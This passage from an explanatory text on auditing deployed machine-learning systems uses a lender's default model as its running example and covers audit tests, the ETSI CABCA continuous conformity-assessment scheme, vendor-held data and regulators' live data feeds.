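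To replay logged cases, the auditor picks 300 past applications at random, runs the stored inputs through the stored version of the model, and compares the results with the logged estimates. A locked model should reproduce them exactly. If someone had altered 1% of the records, or run a different version on 1% of applications, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. For the lender's assistant, whose answers vary, the auditor would instead compare error rates over repeated runs.

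An auditor can check an indicator by recomputing it from raw data. For a lender's default rate, the auditor starts from the list of all loans granted and the payment accounts, and uses separately written code. Using the monitoring team's database would reproduce its omissions. If the lender granted 10,000 loans and the indicator covers 9,896, the auditor asks what happened to the other 104. The timing of defaults can also reveal that staff are postponing them to lower the reported rate. If there are normally about 125 defaults a quarter and staff postpone 100 from the fourth quarter to the fifth, the auditor will find about 25 in the fourth and 225 in the fifth.

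An auditor can test the monitor by inserting known faults. In a copy of the data for a month with a 4% default rate, the auditor changes 100 repaid loans to defaults. This raises the rate to 5%, which should trigger the warning set at 4.6%. The auditor can also blank out incomes or stop one processor's file from arriving. If the monitor detects all of 20 randomly chosen faults, its true detection rate for faults of those kinds could still be as low as 86%. An unannounced test on the live monitor would also show whether anyone responds within the required ten working days. One senior manager should know about this test in advance, so that the lender doesn't suspend lending or retrain its model because of invented defaults.

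**The auditor should trace past alarms to decisions.** For each alarm in a sample, the auditor finds out who opened it, what they concluded, what evidence they had and what the lender did next. A series of alarms closed within seconds, all with the same explanation, suggests that nobody investigated. The auditor should also start from known problems, such as a group of upheld complaints, and ask why there was no alarm. Changes to the alarm limits need checking too, since someone may have raised a limit just before the indicator would have crossed it.

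Firms can fit these tests into their existing audits. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) adapts the usual phases of an information systems audit (planning, fieldwork and reporting) to machine learning systems, and recommends repeating them continuously because these systems change often.

The tests are least useful for detecting a badly chosen measure. If the indicator tracks average predictions, replaying and recomputing will still confirm the 4%. The indicator wouldn't change if the auditor inserted 100 extra defaults, which would reveal the mistake, but only to an auditor who already suspects that defaults are what matter. Someone still has to compare the list of indicators with the harms the system could cause.

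### Continuous auditing based conformity assessment

Continuous auditing began in accounting, and some researchers now want to use it to certify AI systems. Their method is called *continuous auditing based conformity assessment*, or CABCA. In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation for information technology, published a specification for it, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. ETSI presents CABCA as a way to support compliance with the EU AI Act, but acknowledges that the Act doesn't require it.

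The process has six steps:

1. *Scoping.* The provider lists the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to the system. Where they conflict, the law comes first.
2. *Operationalisation.* The provider turns them into measurements. It identifies qualities such as accuracy or freedom from unwanted bias, the risks to each, a requirement that addresses each risk, and a metric with a limit and a frequency. The result is a file that software can read.
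3. *Evidence gathering.* Software collects logs, model versions, data samples and other records, and calculates the metrics.
4. *Analysis.* Software compares the results with the limits and identifies failures.
5. *Reporting.* The system's conformity status changes if necessary, and a report links each finding to its evidence.
6. *Follow-up.* The provider corrects the failures, and the next round of measurement shows whether the correction worked.

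Steps three to five form an assessment cycle, which can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as drift or a security problem. The lender's file might set a limit of 0.6 percentage points on the gap between predicted and actual default rates, to be checked every month and after each new version.

The results can then be assessed in one of three ways. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records its own status. In third-party assessment, an outside body examines the report and evidence. In certification, an accredited body uses the report and evidence to issue or revoke a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate", which the certification body's software could renew or revoke based on live data. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for the decision rules.

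Despite the method's name, its self-assessment path is continuous monitoring rather than continuous auditing, because nobody independent takes part. The other two paths add an independent reviewer, but the provider still chooses the scope and leads the translation into metrics. The outside auditor verifies or accepts those choices where applicable. The assessment also excludes risks that the provider decides to accept. If the lender accepted the risk of bad loans from its broker, the default rate on those loans could double without affecting its conformity status.

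ETSI's example shows how a requirement can weaken when it is turned into a metric. A fictional company has an assistant that summarises customers' messages, and no personal data should appear in clear text in its answers or logs. The metric allows personal data in up to 0.5% of them, partly because detection tools raise false alarms. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the report lists the system as "conformant". At 10,000 answers a month, that rate would mean 30 answers with apparent leaks. The limit may be a sensible trigger for an investigation, but a customer who sees only the status would not learn that the company had replaced a ban with a 0.5% limit.

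In another example, ETSI applies a limit of 0.20 to the population stability index for a demand forecasting system. The index reaches 0.27, and the company plans to retrain on recent data and update how it scales the inputs. The example includes no step for finding out why the index rose, although retraining could make matters worse if the cause was a broken data feed.

In the presentation *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch (2023), one of the method's developers, acknowledges that the process still needs manual assessment, that operationalisation can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality can't be measured.

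CABCA also can't shorten the wait for outcomes. Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute behind the method, says on its page *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* that traditional audits usually take place every six to twelve months and that CABCA eliminates the gaps between them. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) goes further and describes a "continuously valid" declaration of conformity. At the lender, such a declaration would depend partly on the default rate of loans that are a year old.

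### Can an outside auditor trust the evidence?

The firm under audit collects most of the evidence on its own computers and could alter it. To prevent this, Knoblauch and Großmann (2023), in *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, propose that the auditor inspect the collection software and then seal it. The auditor takes a digital fingerprint of the code and settings and checks it with every delivery of evidence. If anyone edits the code or settings, the fingerprint changes. The auditor, not the firm, then calculates the results from the submitted figures. The certification body keeps a register of when each assessment is due, so a firm can't skip a month with bad results unnoticed.

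Sealing protects the calculation but not the data that enter it. If the payment processor stops reporting defaults, the sealed software will still report 4%, calculated from incomplete data. Changes to the sealed set-up also require a new inspection, which could be a burden for the fast-changing systems the method is meant for.

The main pilot in a regulated industry concerned cloud security, not AI. In the EU-funded project EU-SEC, the researchers tested an earlier version of the method on two services that banks and regulators use to exchange sensitive personal data. Software collected evidence automatically, and the certifying body issued a certificate after a successful evaluation. The Spanish bank CaixaBank led the project's work on finance, and the accounting firm PwC took part, according to Finextra's *CaixaBank participates in EU cyber certification R&D project*.

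The project's own report, CORDIS's *The European Security Certification Framework*, concludes that the approach covers the requirements of industries that need high security assurance, such as banking. Knoblauch and Großmann claim only that the pilot confirmed the approach's technical applicability, and they note that it implemented only some of the requirements. Neither account reports how many faults the method found or missed, or how it compared with an ordinary audit of the same services. Cloud security is also easier to monitor, because software can check immediately whether a file is encrypted but not whether a borrower will default.

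*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept on an AI system that answers questions about medical images. The researchers applied parts of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from IG-NB, an association of German bodies that certify such devices. This illustrates how to turn such a questionnaire into measurements, but it can't show how a manufacturer would behave if its certificate depended on the results.

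Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. ETSI (2026) names Großmann, a co-author of the 2023 proposal, as chair of its working group on AI. More independent evidence may come from EMERALD, a later EU project that, according to CORDIS, has prepared operational and financial pilots.

### When the vendor keeps the data

Outside checks are harder when a firm buys its AI system. The Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology that a bank would have for its own model. The bank should still try to understand the vendor's model, monitor it and compare its outputs with real outcomes.

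*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. *Black-box* access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor inspect the system's parameters and internal calculations. *Outside-the-box* access can include code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access is often the most useful for checking monitoring, because studying a model's parameters would not reveal that someone had left 104 loans out of a report.

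Owotogbe and colleagues also drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners also prompted a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which suggests that the literature had not covered dependence on vendors enough. The list has yet to be tried in real audits.

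Vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy their code, and fraudsters who knew a detector's rules could avoid triggering it. Training data may also contain other customers' personal information. However, auditors often don't need the most sensitive material. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model, for example, needed its scores but not its code.

For other questions, the auditor could work inside a sealed computing environment on the vendor's premises and take away only the results. The buyer can also negotiate for logs, notice of updates and permission to publish its findings. A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor, which is an argument for regulators to require them.

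In another approach, from ETSI, a provider's assessment software can query the vendor's software for a component's conformity status, so each company is responsible for its own part. The vendor does not have to disclose its data, but its overall result can hide one customer's problem. If a vendor serves 20 lenders of equal size, and the default rate is 5% at one and 4% at the others, the average is 4.05%, so the affected lender still has to check its own loans.

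### Should regulators receive live feeds?

A regulator with live data from many firms could detect problems that no single firm can. Suppose ten lenders use the same vendor's model, each grants 10,000 loans a month, and the default rate rises from 4% to 4.2% at all of them. At each lender, the rise is only about one standard error and looks like chance. Across all 100,000 loans, it is more than three standard errors. The regulator would also have its own dated copy of the figures, so a firm could not later change them unnoticed.

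The regulator would need people to interpret the data. If 100 lenders each produced 52 false alarms a year, it would receive 100 a week. A central store of lending or patient records would also attract hackers, though firms could reduce this risk by sending totals instead of individual records. Firms under constant observation might choose indicators that rarely look bad. The Phoenix incentives gave managers a reason to improve the official waiting times, and a live feed would have delivered the wrong times sooner without correcting them.

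People may also mistake the regulator's silence for approval. If a supervisor receives the lender's figures for eight months while the default rate stands at 5%, and says nothing, the lender's managers may conclude that 5% is acceptable. If the lender later faces enforcement, its lawyers can argue that the supervisor knew. Customers may assume that the supervisor is checking the figures, even if nobody has read them. The supervisor may also become reluctant to criticise a model whose decline it overlooked, just as auditors may be reluctant to criticise their own work.

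Supporters of live feeds can answer that supervisors already receive regular financial reports from banks, and that receiving them does not amount to approving every loan. A regulator could state in writing that receiving data is not approval, and publish which alerts its staff will read. This would weaken the lender's legal argument but would probably do less to change what managers and customers assume. However, a regulator that refuses the data and waits for complaints may learn of a widespread fault long after it could have found it in the figures.

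Regulators could instead receive summaries. In ETSI's scheme, they would get a system's conformity status, its deviations on risk and the links to legal requirements. The certification body would also get test protocols, results and audit logs. Summaries are easier to read, but they depend on the provider's choice of measures. A regulator that relies on them needs the right to demand the underlying records and recompute the figures.

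There is also a much stronger case for sending regulators frequent data on approval rates by ethnic group, which are available the same day, than on default rates, which are a year old.
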